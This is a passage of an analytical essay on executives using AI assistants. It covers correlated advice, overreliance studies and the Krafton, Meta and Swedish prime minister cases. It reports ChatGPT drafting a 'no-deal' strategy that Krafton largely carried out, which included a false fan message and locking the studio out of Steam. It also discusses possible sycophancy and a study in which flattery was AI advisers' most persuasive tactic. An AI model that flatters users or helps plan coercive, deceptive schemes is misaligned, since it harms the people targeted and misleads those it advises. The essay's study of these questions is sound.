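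Kim and colleagues used real résumés to test how much it matters whether companies choose different models. In their simulation, each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' choices had been unrelated, only 0.3% would have been left out (0.75²⁰). Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too. But if one model underrates an applicant, the others are likely to rank that applicant low as well.

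The same could happen to strategies. If most models rate an unusual plan poorly, it may not reach the board of any company in an industry. Even a sound recommendation can lose its value when competitors follow it too. If every bolt maker asks an assistant how to stand out and gets similar suggestions, they may all launch the same premium range.

Monoculture can also narrow what a leader hears from outside her company. McDonald and Westphal found that chief executives ask managers at other firms about strategy. If those managers have consulted similar assistants, they may give a chief executive the same advice her own assistant gave her.

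### When staff write their briefings with the same tools

Staff who share an assistant can narrow the range of views a leader hears even if she never uses one, as in the earlier example of five advisers with nearly identical memos. She still receives separate briefings, but part of the judgement in each may come from the same model. Talking to the assistant before a meeting could also bring opposing advisers closer together, as the ordinary assistant did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

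How much this matters depends on what the staff ask the assistant to do. If the head of operations writes down what he knows about the engineers and asks only for better grammar, the view is still his. An assistant could also help a nervous employee state an objection clearly. But if the head of operations asks the assistant what to recommend and then edits the answer, its reasoning may replace his own. The two briefings could be equally polished, so the chief executive could not tell from the writing which one contains an independent judgement.

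Shared tools can also make each briefing more accurate, and the formula can be used to calculate how much improvement would offset the more closely correlated errors. Suppose the five advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.2 when they write alone and 0.8 when they share an assistant. If each adviser's typical error stays at $10 million, the error of their average rises from $6.0 million to $9.2 million. To reverse that increase, the assistant would have to cut each adviser's error by roughly a third, to about $6.5 million. With a smaller improvement, the average of the briefings would be less accurate than before, even though each briefing was more accurate. If the correlation rose only to 0.4, an improvement of about 17% would be enough.

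These correlations are invented because direct evidence on executive briefings is missing. Kohli tested models answering questions by themselves, as did Kim and colleagues, not employees who add their own knowledge to a draft. In a direct test, researchers would give several teams the same decision, let some use an assistant, and count how many different recommendations and reasons reached the executive. They would also need to check whether facts that only one person knew reached the executive, since a briefing could omit them and look just as thorough.

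There is better evidence on how readers react when they learn that someone used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who had less trust in people who disclosed using AI. The experiments covered tasks from communication to analysis, and OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of the journal that published them, lists subordinates among the people who disclosed. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) attributes the loss of trust to doubts about whether using AI was legitimate. In experiments published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, Meyers, Bigman and colleagues also found that supervisors trusted reports less if they learned that AI had played a part.

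A chief executive who trusts AI-assisted briefings less could avoid giving a generic one too much weight. But she could also dismiss the remark about the engineers because an assistant tidied the paragraph around it. Lower trust also doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors, because she might trust each of five AI-assisted briefings a little less and still count them as five independent opinions.

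It also gives employees a reason to keep quiet about using AI, as more than a third of AI users in Charter's survey had done at some point. They may also not think it worth mentioning, since Euronews (2025) reports that professionals view their own use of AI leniently. Asking who used AI could therefore mislead a chief executive. If the finance chief and the head of strategy both used an assistant but only the finance chief admits it, she may discount his objection and accept the head of strategy's briefing as independent.

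## When relying on AI instead of colleagues makes decisions worse

A narrower range of views doesn't always lead to worse decisions. If a chief executive stops asking a colleague who usually forecasts badly and instead asks an assistant that usually forecasts well, her decisions may be no worse. They get worse if she gives the assistant's answers more weight than they deserve, or if the colleague had information that the assistant lacked.

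### What counts as overreliance

Overreliance means giving AI advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, given the other advice available. It is different from frequent use, and from trust, which an accurate assistant may deserve. An executive can ask an assistant forty questions a day without overrelying on it if they check the answers that matter, but may be overrelying on it if they ask one question and stake an acquisition on the answer.

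Suppose an assistant answers 80% of a company's yes-or-no questions correctly, the finance chief answers 65% correctly, and nothing about a question shows which of them is right. The chief executive should follow the assistant whenever the two disagree. She will then be wrong on a fifth of the questions, but any other policy would make her wrong more often. She would be relying on the assistant too much if she followed it even when the finance chief could show her a signed contract that proved it wrong.

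Researchers often use a simpler measure, which is how often people follow AI when it is wrong. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions in AI-assisted decisions, treats this as equivalent to over-reliance. By that measure, the chief executive over-relies on every question the assistant gets wrong, even though she has no way to do better. The measure is more informative when people could have spotted the error with a little effort.

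### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

*Research*, a Harvard Business Review article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), describes the closest direct test of asking AI instead of colleagues. Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and then consulted either ChatGPT or their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

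Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons. ChatGPT relies on historical trends and lacks the emotional caution that might make a person hesitate after a long rise in the price. People may also defer to it because it seems authoritative, and the social dynamics of a peer group may have mattered too. The researchers recommend combining AI with discussion and critical thinking.

The article's library abstract omits the size of each group, how participants were sorted into groups, the dates, how far ahead they forecast, the version of ChatGPT and the size of the errors. If participants chose their own group, those who chose ChatGPT might have differed from those who chose to talk. Comparing each group's forecasts with its earlier ones helps, but it doesn't rule out that one group was already more inclined to become optimistic.

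Using only one company's shares is a bigger problem. Suppose Nvidia's shares cost $100 and both groups first forecast $106. After consulting, the ChatGPT group forecasts $112 and the peer group $103. If the price ends at $101, talking to peers improved the forecast and ChatGPT made it worse. A final price of $115 would reverse that result, even though the groups had changed their minds in the same way. Recruiting 3,000 people instead of 300 wouldn't solve this, because they would all be forecasting the same price. If they looked only a month ahead, one piece of company news could have determined which group was more accurate.

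The shift towards optimism is therefore better evidence than the loss of accuracy. It also fits the worry that executives may already be too hopeful about their own plans. However, much stronger models have replaced those available when the article appeared in July 2025. Talking to peers in an experiment may also be more useful than asking subordinates, who have reasons to say what the boss wants to hear. And in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary assistant reduced people's errors on tasks that had a correct answer, so AI doesn't make every forecast worse.

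### How models extend a trend

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are too inclined to extrapolate, or expect a recent trend to continue. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the weekly returns of ten unnamed stocks over 12 weeks and asked it to rank the stocks by how well they would do the following week. They repeated this for 1,283 contests that people had already entered on Forcerank, a stock-ranking website.

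GPT-4o put the most weight on the latest weeks, so it favoured stocks that had just risen. In this period, those stocks tended to do worse the next week, so the stocks it ranked higher did slightly worse on average. People on Forcerank also extrapolated, but they gave more weight to losses, while the model gave more weight to recent gains. That difference could explain why ChatGPT raised executives' forecasts for Nvidia, whose shares had climbed steeply since early 2023, while talking to other people lowered them.

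In another test, Chen and colleagues randomly selected 500 combinations of a stock and a month from 1926 to 2023. For each one, they gave GPT-4o the stock's monthly returns over the previous ten years and asked for a forecast. The forecasts averaged 2.0%. The stocks had averaged 1.38% a month in that data, and they went on to return an average of 1.12%.

GPT-4o was also asked for a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time, with a 10% chance of the return being below the range and a 10% chance of it being above. The ranges contained only about 69% of the actual returns, with 19% above the range and 11% below it. GPT-4o was too optimistic on average, but it also underestimated how often a stock would rise very sharply.

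A better prompt might correct only part of this. Chen and colleagues tried asking the model to reason step by step and to avoid behavioural biases. Their most effective prompt, which had the model first reflect on research about investors' extrapolation and then rewrite the request, reduced the excess by only about 30%. Asking a second assistant might not help. When the researchers repeated a test on the whole stock market with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both extrapolated much as GPT-4o did.

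The results were very similar when the researchers relabelled the share returns as quarterly changes in cash flow. An executive who pastes in three good quarters and asks about the fourth could therefore get an overly hopeful answer. But GPT-4o gave less optimistic answers when given a chart of prices instead of a chart of returns, even though both showed the same history.

These tests can't prove what happened in the Nvidia experiment, because the researchers hid the stocks' names to keep GPT-4o from recalling what had happened to them. An executive asking about Nvidia would have named it, so ChatGPT could have used what it had learned about the company.

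The tests also don't show that people forecast better. The earlier version of the research, *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024), cites a survey in which executives gave ranges they were 80% confident would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell inside them only 36% of the time. Executives' forecasts for their own companies are often poor too. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) collected sales forecasts from over 6,000 American firms over five years and paid for accuracy. The forecasts were still biased and too precise, especially at smaller firms. A chief executive who rejects an optimistic AI forecast in favour of her sales team's may end up with a worse forecast.

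### A tournament that the models won

The best evidence that AI can judge business prospects better than experienced people comes from *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). The researchers chose 30 American technology projects raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays towards products that don't yet exist. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the results in training. The researchers collected every prediction between October 31 and November 2, 2025, while the projects were still raising money and nobody could look up the results. They also published the predictions before the results were known.

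Everyone judged the projects from summaries of about 500 words, which described the product, the team and the risks but left out names and the amount raised so far. Each model made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects twice with the order reversed the second time. The projects were then ranked by how many comparisons they won.

The researchers recruited 346 American managers with experience of evaluating business alternatives. Each manager compared three pairs of projects, and together they covered the same 870 comparisons. The researchers also recruited three current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as investment banking, consulting and venture capital. Each student was filmed ranking all 30 projects on paper, without AI.

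Csaszar and colleagues scored each ranking by its correlation with the actual ranking of projects by money raised, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. They also counted how many pairs of projects each ranking put in the right order. The last column below shows how much money a forecaster's top five projects raised, as a share of the total for the five that raised the most.

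| Who ranked the projects | Correlation with the result | Pairs in the right order | Money found by top five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% | Less than 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The difference between Gemini and the combined managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The evidence that Gemini beat the best investor is weaker (p = 0.063), because there were only 30 projects. Gemini's lead over the best investor is also smaller than some summaries suggest. NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* reports that the best investor got about 60% of pairs right, but the paper's detailed results give 67%.

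Judging AI by the best model somewhat overstates how well it would do for an executive, who has to choose an assistant before seeing the results. An executive might reasonably have chosen a Claude model, since these do well on common tests of ability, but they scored near the bottom of the models in this test. Even so, the average correlation across the 19 models was about 0.51, slightly higher than the best investor's. In a second test with 26 projects and no human competitors, the models' scores were a little lower, and those that had done well the first time tended to do well again.

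The managers scored 85% in the last column despite their poor overall ranking. This is possible because two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the money that went to the top five. A forecaster who put both in the top five would score well even after ranking the other 28 almost at random. The combined managers would have been more useful than any of the three experts to an investor looking for one great success, but of little use to a company choosing between two ordinary projects.

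The tournament also removed colleagues' main advantage, because everyone read the same summary, written by another AI model, and nobody could call a supplier or ask a former employee about the founders. Csaszar and colleagues say their result applies best to early screening, when a company has to rank many opportunities from standard information and the outcome depends on the market. They note that an acquisition also depends on how well the buyer combines the two companies. In the acquisition example, that would include whether the competitor's engineers stay.

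### Why adding the best expert did not help

When Csaszar and colleagues combined the best investor's ranking of technology ventures with Gemini's, the correlation with the actual results fell from 0.74 for Gemini alone to 0.67. "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases," Csaszar says in the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*. The researchers call this an augmentation trap, meaning that adding human judgement can make a more accurate machine forecast worse.

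Their method gave the two rankings equal weight, which is a poor way to combine a strong forecaster with a weaker one. The investor's ranking might have helped if it had counted for less. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests otherwise. If r is the correlation between the two rankings, an equal combination should have a correlation with the result of about:

(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2 + 2r)

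For this to equal 0.67, r must be about 0.58. At that value, even the best weighting of the two would have scored about 0.74, the same as Gemini alone, so the investor had seen little in the summaries that Gemini had missed.

This result is a good reason not to ask a colleague to reread a document that an assistant has already assessed. It is much weaker evidence against consulting a colleague who has other information. The researchers combined finished rankings, so the result also doesn't show what would happen if an expert and a model discussed each project.

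### Following wrong answers

Even an accurate assistant makes mistakes, and a person who could catch them may not try. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people have to say how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. Many answer 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five.

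The first experiment had 359 participants. About a third worked alone, and the others could ask a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. Instructions hidden from participants made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to AI solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Their confidence was also higher, at 77% compared with 65% for people working alone, and it did not clearly fall when they had received more wrong answers.

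When participants asked the AI and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports that people accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but doesn't mention that this covers only puzzles on which they chose to ask. Participants asked on about 53% of the puzzles for which the AI was set to be wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

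Accuracy fell from 45.8% to 31.5%, and this drop of about 14 percentage points is a better measure of the harm. Even 42% overstates it, because the AI gave the same wrong answers that tempt people anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

Access to AI may have helped overall. If the AI was right half the time, people with access would have averaged about 51% accuracy, compared with 46% for people working alone. With these numbers, access raises accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. That assumes people would use a less reliable assistant in the same way, which they might not if they noticed its errors. Shaw and Nave also write that deferring to a statistically superior system can be optimal.

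The third experiment gives better evidence of overreliance, because it shows that people could have caught more of the errors. Some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance to win $20, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They still accepted most of the AI's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% among people without payment or feedback. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

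In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not clearly change how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Executives are often short of time too. A rushed executive may do better with a good assistant than without one, but how well she does will depend heavily on whether the assistant is right.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the experiments as important for anyone who manages people. But the participants were not executives, and the puzzles have answers that anyone can check with simple arithmetic. A chief executive can't check a forecast of an acquisition's savings that way. She may be more careful because more is at stake, but she has fewer ways to find an error.

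### Learning how much to trust an assistant

People usually learn whom to trust by seeing who turns out to be right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested whether this works with AI. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. The researchers told some AI advisers to always argue for the correct answer, some to do so half the time and some to always argue for the wrong answer.

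When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they learned quickly, following the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful AI 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Participants tended to trust the AI from the start and trusted it less only after seeing evidence of mistakes.

In the last experiment, some participants had human advisers instead of AI. Jones and colleagues gave the human and AI advisers comparable records of accuracy, but participants followed the AI 83% of the time and the people 65%. This comparison is closer to an executive's choice between an assistant and a colleague, although the human advisers were other participants, not longtime colleagues. The AI may also have argued better. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with persuading people.

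A leader can get feedback on some decisions but not others. If she asks an assistant for monthly sales forecasts, she will know within a year how accurate its forecasts are. But if she asks which of two markets to enter, she may never find out how the other would have turned out. If the forecasts are accurate, she could come to trust the assistant on strategy too, where she has no evidence that it is as accurate.

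### When a weaker forecast is still worth hearing

Suppose a chief executive wants to know next year's sales. Her AI assistant's forecasts are typically off by $8 million, and her head of sales's forecasts by $12 million. Neither tends to forecast too high or too low. If she can use only one forecast, she should use the assistant's. But averaging the two may be more accurate, because their errors partly cancel when one is too high and the other is too low.

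How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors (ρ), the same quantity that determines how many opinions a group of similar advisers is worth. The typical error of a simple average of the two forecasts is:

½ × √(8² + 12² + 2 × ρ × 8 × 12)

If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the average has a typical error of about $7.2 million, which is better than the assistant alone. If ρ is 0.5, the typical error rises to about $8.7 million, which is worse than the assistant alone. The average and the assistant are equally accurate when ρ is 0.25.

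A simple average gives the head of sales too much weight, since his forecasts are less accurate. The table shows what the chief executive could achieve with the best weights.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Typical error of the simple average | Typical error with the best weights | Best weight for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.2 million | $6.7 million | 69% |
| 0.25 | $8.0 million | $7.3 million | 75% |
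| 0.5 | $8.7 million | $7.9 million | 86% |
| 0.67 | $9.2 million | $8.0 million | 100% |

If the errors are unrelated and she ignores the head of sales, she relies too much on the assistant, giving it all the weight when the best weight is 69%. Her typical error is then $8 million instead of $6.7 million. Giving the assistant all the weight is correct if the correlation between the errors, ρ, is about 0.67, which is the assistant's typical error divided by the head of sales's (8/12). If the correlation is lower, the head of sales's forecast can improve the result when she gives it the right weight.

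She is unlikely to know the correlation, ρ, exactly, but she doesn't need to. If she gives the assistant's forecast three-quarters of the weight, the combined forecast is more accurate than the assistant's alone as long as ρ is below about 0.53. If the errors are unrelated, this weighting does almost as well as the best one. Weighting the two forecasts equally is riskier, and people tend to do it when they want to be fair to a colleague.

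Past forecasts can give her a rough idea of ρ. If the assistant and the head of sales overestimated sales in the same years, his forecast probably adds little. He may be looking at the same market reports as the assistant, or have asked an assistant himself. If he writes down his own forecast before consulting an assistant, his errors are more likely to be independent of the assistant's.

Averaging an assistant's forecast with a colleague's is less useful when the colleague knows something specific. Suppose the assistant forecasts sales of $200 million and the head of sales forecasts $180 million, because a customer who buys $20 million a year has told him it is leaving. Nobody has entered this in the company's records, so the assistant's forecast doesn't account for it. If the chief executive averages the two forecasts and gives the assistant's three-quarters of the weight, she will expect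 $195 million. If she asks the head of sales why his forecast is lower, she can subtract the lost customer from the assistant's forecast and expect $180 million. She would do this even if his forecasts were usually much worse, because she is relying on the fact, not on his skill at forecasting.

A person whose judgment is weaker than the assistant's is therefore most worth consulting when they have information that the assistant lacks. The investor in the Kickstarter tournament had only the summary that Gemini had read, so his view wasn't needed alongside Gemini's. The head of operations in the acquisition example might be a poor judge of what the competitor is worth, but the chief executive should still ask him about the engineers.

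## Three leaders on record: Krafton, Meta and the Swedish prime minister

Experiments and surveys describe what many people do on average. A documented case can show what advice one leader received about a real decision and what happened next, but not how common the pattern is. The most detailed case, at the video game company Krafton, became public only because of a lawsuit. When an executive asks ChatGPT about a bad plan and then drops it, nobody has a reason to sue, so the case is less likely to become public.

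### The payment that Krafton wanted to avoid

In October 2021, the South Korean company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio behind the underwater survival game Subnautica. It paid $500 million upfront and agreed to an earnout, a later payment to the sellers that depends on how well the business does. A dispute between the two sides went to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate cases. The judge's opinion in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Will (2026), draws on a three-day trial and more than 1,500 exhibits, including executives' private messages.

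Krafton owed nothing extra on the studio's first $69.8 million of revenue, counted over its best four consecutive quarters. It owed $3.12 for each dollar above that, up to a total payment of $250 million. Revenue of $100 million would therefore have cost Krafton about $94 million, and revenue of about $150 million would have cost it the full amount.

A buyer with such a contract could save money by delaying the next game, so the sellers had negotiated protections. The studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, would control its operations, including release dates, as long as at least one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for causes such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

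### From the forecast to the dismissals

By May 2025, the studio was preparing to release an early version of Subnautica 2 in August. Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million in its base case and $242.2 million in its best case. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase and felt the company had overpaid. On May 20, he told Cleveland that he would have to answer for the payment's effect on the studio's book value, and asked whether there was a need to rush the release. Cleveland replied that a delay would increase the risk, and that it was better to launch early and improve the game with players' feedback.

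At a review a week later, some Krafton executives said the game was not ready. Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, told a colleague he was starting to think people were making excuses not to pay.

By the end of May, Kim had brought in the legal department and Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development. Park told him the game was not in such bad shape, so its readiness could be debatable in a lawsuit. On June 2, she warned him that firing the leaders for cause would probably not cancel the earnout if the game met its sales goal. She said Krafton would gain little except the satisfaction of punishing them, and would risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation.

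Kim then consulted ChatGPT and soon complained to Park, "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the ..." The word "starts" may mean that earlier answers had been more hopeful, although the message is a translation from Korean. Kim also asked Park to contact the legal department and to call him.

At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim formed a task force called Project X, which was to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked ChatGPT what to do if the negotiations failed. It produced a strategy for a "no-deal" scenario, and Kim shared this with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Will found that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month, and described three of them in detail:

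| What ChatGPT recommended | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Tell fans early and often that the priority was quality and their trust, so that the dispute would look less like a large company against a small studio | Posted a message on the studio's websites saying it had asked the founders to lead the game again, and falsely adding that they were considering it |
| Secure control of publishing rights and of access to the game's code | Locked the studio out of publishing on Steam, the largest online store for its PC games |
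| Prepare materials for a legal defence | Sent a letter demanding that the founders return to their old roles, and collected evidence of Cleveland's work on films |

Without Steam, the studio could not release the game as planned, and Gill began to negotiate. When the talks stalled, Yoon wrote to Kim on June 27 that a takeover might be easier. "Set a date," Kim replied. On July 1, Krafton sent dismissal letters to Gill, Cleveland and McGuire. Its only stated reason was that the three intended to release the game too early.

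### The ruling and the settlement

Fortis Advisors, representing the former shareholders, sued nine days later. Krafton had defended the dismissals by saying the game was not ready. After the suit, it argued instead that the founders had concealed how little they worked and that all three leaders had downloaded confidential files.

Will rejected both arguments on March 16, 2026, finding no intentional dishonesty in the founders' smaller roles or in the downloads. Cleveland was working about four hours a week, mainly on a film adaptation, but Krafton had known that the founders had smaller roles and accepted it. The downloads were wrong, but the three had been trying to protect the studio's work and had returned the files.

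She reinstated Gill as chief executive, with authority over the early release, and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. She did not reinstate the founders, because the contract required only one of the three to be employed for the studio to keep its independence. She moved the earnout deadline from the end of 2025 to September 15, 2026, to make up for the 258 days Gill had been out of his job, and let the sellers extend it by another six months. She left damages for a second phase of the case.

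After the ruling, Gill's lawyers complained to the judge that Krafton had announced the launch through a leaked memo and that the announcement should have been Gill's to make, according to Windows Central's *Subnautica 2 devs have more legal beef with publisher Krafton*. The game came out in May 2026. Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026) reports that it sold more than 4 million copies, enough to trigger the earnout.

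On July 1, 2026, the two sides announced a settlement and agreed to drop all pending proceedings. Krafton will pay bonuses to everyone at the studio in three annual instalments. Gill, who has left again, said the development team would receive significantly more than the original deal provided. The settlement came before any ruling on damages, and there is no sign that an appeals court reviewed the March decision.

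### Kim heard the objections

Some press coverage presented Kim as listening to ChatGPT instead of people. *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million* (Gioino, 2026) reported that he bypassed his own legal team and that the judge said executives are expected to exercise independent human judgement. Will's opinion does not contain that remark about judgement, and in her account the legal department was involved before Park's warning of June 2.

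Kim gave a similar account under oath. According to PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT on the Subnautica 2*, he testified that he had talked to the legal, finance, corporate and public relations teams, and had also searched on ChatGPT to get faster answers. GamesRadar's *Krafton CEO confirms he actually searched on ChatGPT for faster answers* reports that he compared it to a Google search. He had an obvious interest in making ChatGPT sound unimportant, and Krafton had earlier denied that he consulted it at all. But his messages to Park support the main point, because they show him asking people for advice on the same day he asked ChatGPT.

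The opinion makes it possible to trace several views that went against Kim's plans:

| View | Who held it | Did Kim hear it? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying the game would increase the risk | Cleveland | Yes, on May 20 | Krafton blocked the August release |
| The game was in reasonable shape, so its readiness would be debatable in court | Park | Yes, around June 1 | Krafton gave lack of readiness as its only reason for the dismissals, then stopped relying on it in court |
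| Dismissing the leaders with cause would probably not cancel the earnout | Park | Yes, on June 2 | Krafton dismissed them a month later |
| Cancelling the earnout would be difficult | ChatGPT | Yes, on June 2 | Kim asked for other ways to put pressure on the studio |
| Colleagues might be making excuses not to pay | Oliveira | No sign that he did | Oliveira had told a colleague |

Displacement therefore explains little of what went wrong. Kim asked Park, heard her frank answer and did not heed it. Only Oliveira's suspicion fits the pattern of employee silence, and no evidence links it to ChatGPT.

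ChatGPT's first answer matched Park's warning. It may not have been an independent second view, since Kim could have included her warning in his question, but it was not the answer he wanted. Another critic would probably not have changed his mind, because he had already heard two objections to cancelling the earnout and kept looking for a way to avoid paying it.

### A settled aim and a new question

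Park had warned that the earnout would still be due if the game met its sales goal, but a studio that can't publish its game is much less likely to meet it. An expert witness testified that the contract gave Krafton an incentive to delay releases, and that the sellers' control over the studio was their main protection against this. Because of the settlement, Will never decided whether Krafton's main purpose had been to deprive the sellers of the earnout, but she did find that Krafton was focused on avoiding the cost in June 2025.

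Kim seems to have taken the objections as information about which methods would fail, not as reasons to reconsider his aim. His questions changed from "Can we cancel the earnout?", which an adviser can answer with a no, to "What should we do if there is no deal?", which assumes that the fight will go on. An assistant can answer the second question in detail without ever discussing whether Krafton should pay the earnout.

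That option deserved a discussion. Krafton's analysis put the studio's value to the company at about $93.5 million, less than half of the forecast earnout, and Kim kept returning to that comparison. But he had already agreed to the formula, so a low valuation was no reason to expect Krafton could avoid the payment. It would have been more useful to compare paying with fighting, taking into account the expense of a lawsuit, the delay to the game and the loss of the people who ran the studio.

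It is harder to say whether ChatGPT was sycophantic. Helping someone pursue an aim can simply be doing what they asked, and the strategy included advice that Krafton seek outside consultation. It would look more like sycophancy if ChatGPT had started with a clear warning and dropped it because Kim was annoyed, but only the full conversations could show whether that happened.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat he described to Park on June 2. According to the aggregator Particle.news' *Krafton CEO Admits ChatGPT Use as Subnautica 2 Trial Wraps in Delaware*, he was concerned that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, could use company information. The law firm Sidley points out in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that executives' prompts can become evidence in court, but the court could not examine the chats Kim had deleted.

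The deletions also affect what the case can show about AI advice. The "no-deal" strategy survived in the messages between Kim and Yoon because Kim thought it worth sharing. If ChatGPT had also told him several times that the plan would end in a lawsuit, he would have had less reason to forward those answers. The surviving material may therefore make the assistant look more willing to help than it was, but the missing chats could equally contain worse advice.

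The case also cannot show what Kim would have done without ChatGPT. He was considering dismissals before the June 2 chat. On June 4, Yoon circulated a draft announcement to fans saying that the game would be late and that the founders had not been involved in it. Will dates the "no-deal" strategy to around the same time, so ChatGPT may have organised ideas that Kim's staff already had. A consultant or an eager subordinate could have written a similar plan.

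ChatGPT probably made the plan easier to get. If Kim had needed a colleague to spend two days writing it, that colleague might have asked what it was for or shown it to Park. With ChatGPT, he didn't have to persuade anyone that the plan was a good idea. But he shared the result, and Yoon and the legal department helped carry out parts of it, so people at Krafton still had chances to object.

Overreliance is also an incomplete explanation, because Kim took ChatGPT's advice selectively. He resisted its answer that cancelling would be difficult, which was close to Park's own view, and followed the strategy that suited his aim. A leader who uses an assistant this way can ignore good advice and act on bad advice without trusting the assistant very much.

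### An agent that answers instead of staff

According to a 2026 Reuters report, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg has been developing a "CEO agent", an AI system that retrieves answers he would otherwise have to get through layers of staff. Park was able to object, though unsuccessfully, but an employee whom an agent bypasses may never learn that there was a question.

Bypassing people could still give Zuckerberg a more accurate picture, because each layer of management filters what it passes on. Suppose an engineer's report that a product will be late has to go through three managers. If each manager passes on bad news 70% of the time, it reaches the chief executive about 34% of the time (0.7³). An agent that finds all the bad news employees write down would do better than the managers if employees write down more than 34% of it.

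These numbers are invented, and the comparison could change once employees know that the chief executive's agent reads their documents. An engineer who would admit a delay in a private project file may describe it more cautiously if Zuckerberg could see it that afternoon. Employees would then filter information when they write documents instead of when they report upwards.

When a chief executive asks an agent instead of staff, managers also stop hearing what the chief executive is asking about. A manager who hears that the chief executive is asking about a launch date knows to raise any doubts then, for instance that the team has skipped a safety test to meet the date.

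Looking up last week's sales this way doesn't narrow the range of views an executive hears, but an agent's summary of how well a product is doing could replace several different answers from people. The reported use shows that an executive can bypass people, but not that Zuckerberg now hears fewer views.

### A prime minister's second opinions

In August 2025, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* that he quite often used AI assistants for a second opinion. He named ChatGPT and Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral. He described asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite.

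The Guardian reported the criticism that followed. An editorial in the newspaper *Aftonbladet* accused Kristersson of falling for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said that AI cannot give a meaningful opinion on political ideas and reflects the views of the people who built it. She also warned that relying on AI for simple things could lead to overconfidence in it. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she said. Kristersson's spokesman, Tom Samuelsson, replied that no security-sensitive information went into the assistants and that the prime minister used them more to get a rough idea.

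The reply deals with secrecy and, to some extent, overreliance, since a rough idea should carry less weight than a considered recommendation. It doesn't address Dignum's concern about whose views the assistants reflect. Using two assistants from companies on different continents might help a little, but models from different developers often share preferences and errors. If several heads of government ask similar assistants what others have done, they may all get the same few well-known examples.

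As Kristersson described it, though, the habit is one of the better ways to use an assistant. Asking for a second opinion implies that he has already formed his own, and asking for the opposite view invites arguments against it. Kristersson said he asked for alternatives, whereas Kim asked for help after hearing that his plan would probably fail. A prime minister also hears objections from opposition parties and journalists whether he wants them or not. A chief executive's critics mostly work for her, so an assistant is less likely to leave him without critics than her.

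This is still a politician's description of his own habits, and nobody has published the chats. The order in which he consults people and AI would matter too. An assistant can add an argument his advisers missed if he hears from them first, but if he brings its answer to the meeting, they may spend their time responding to it and never offer their own.

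## Assigned critics, human and machine

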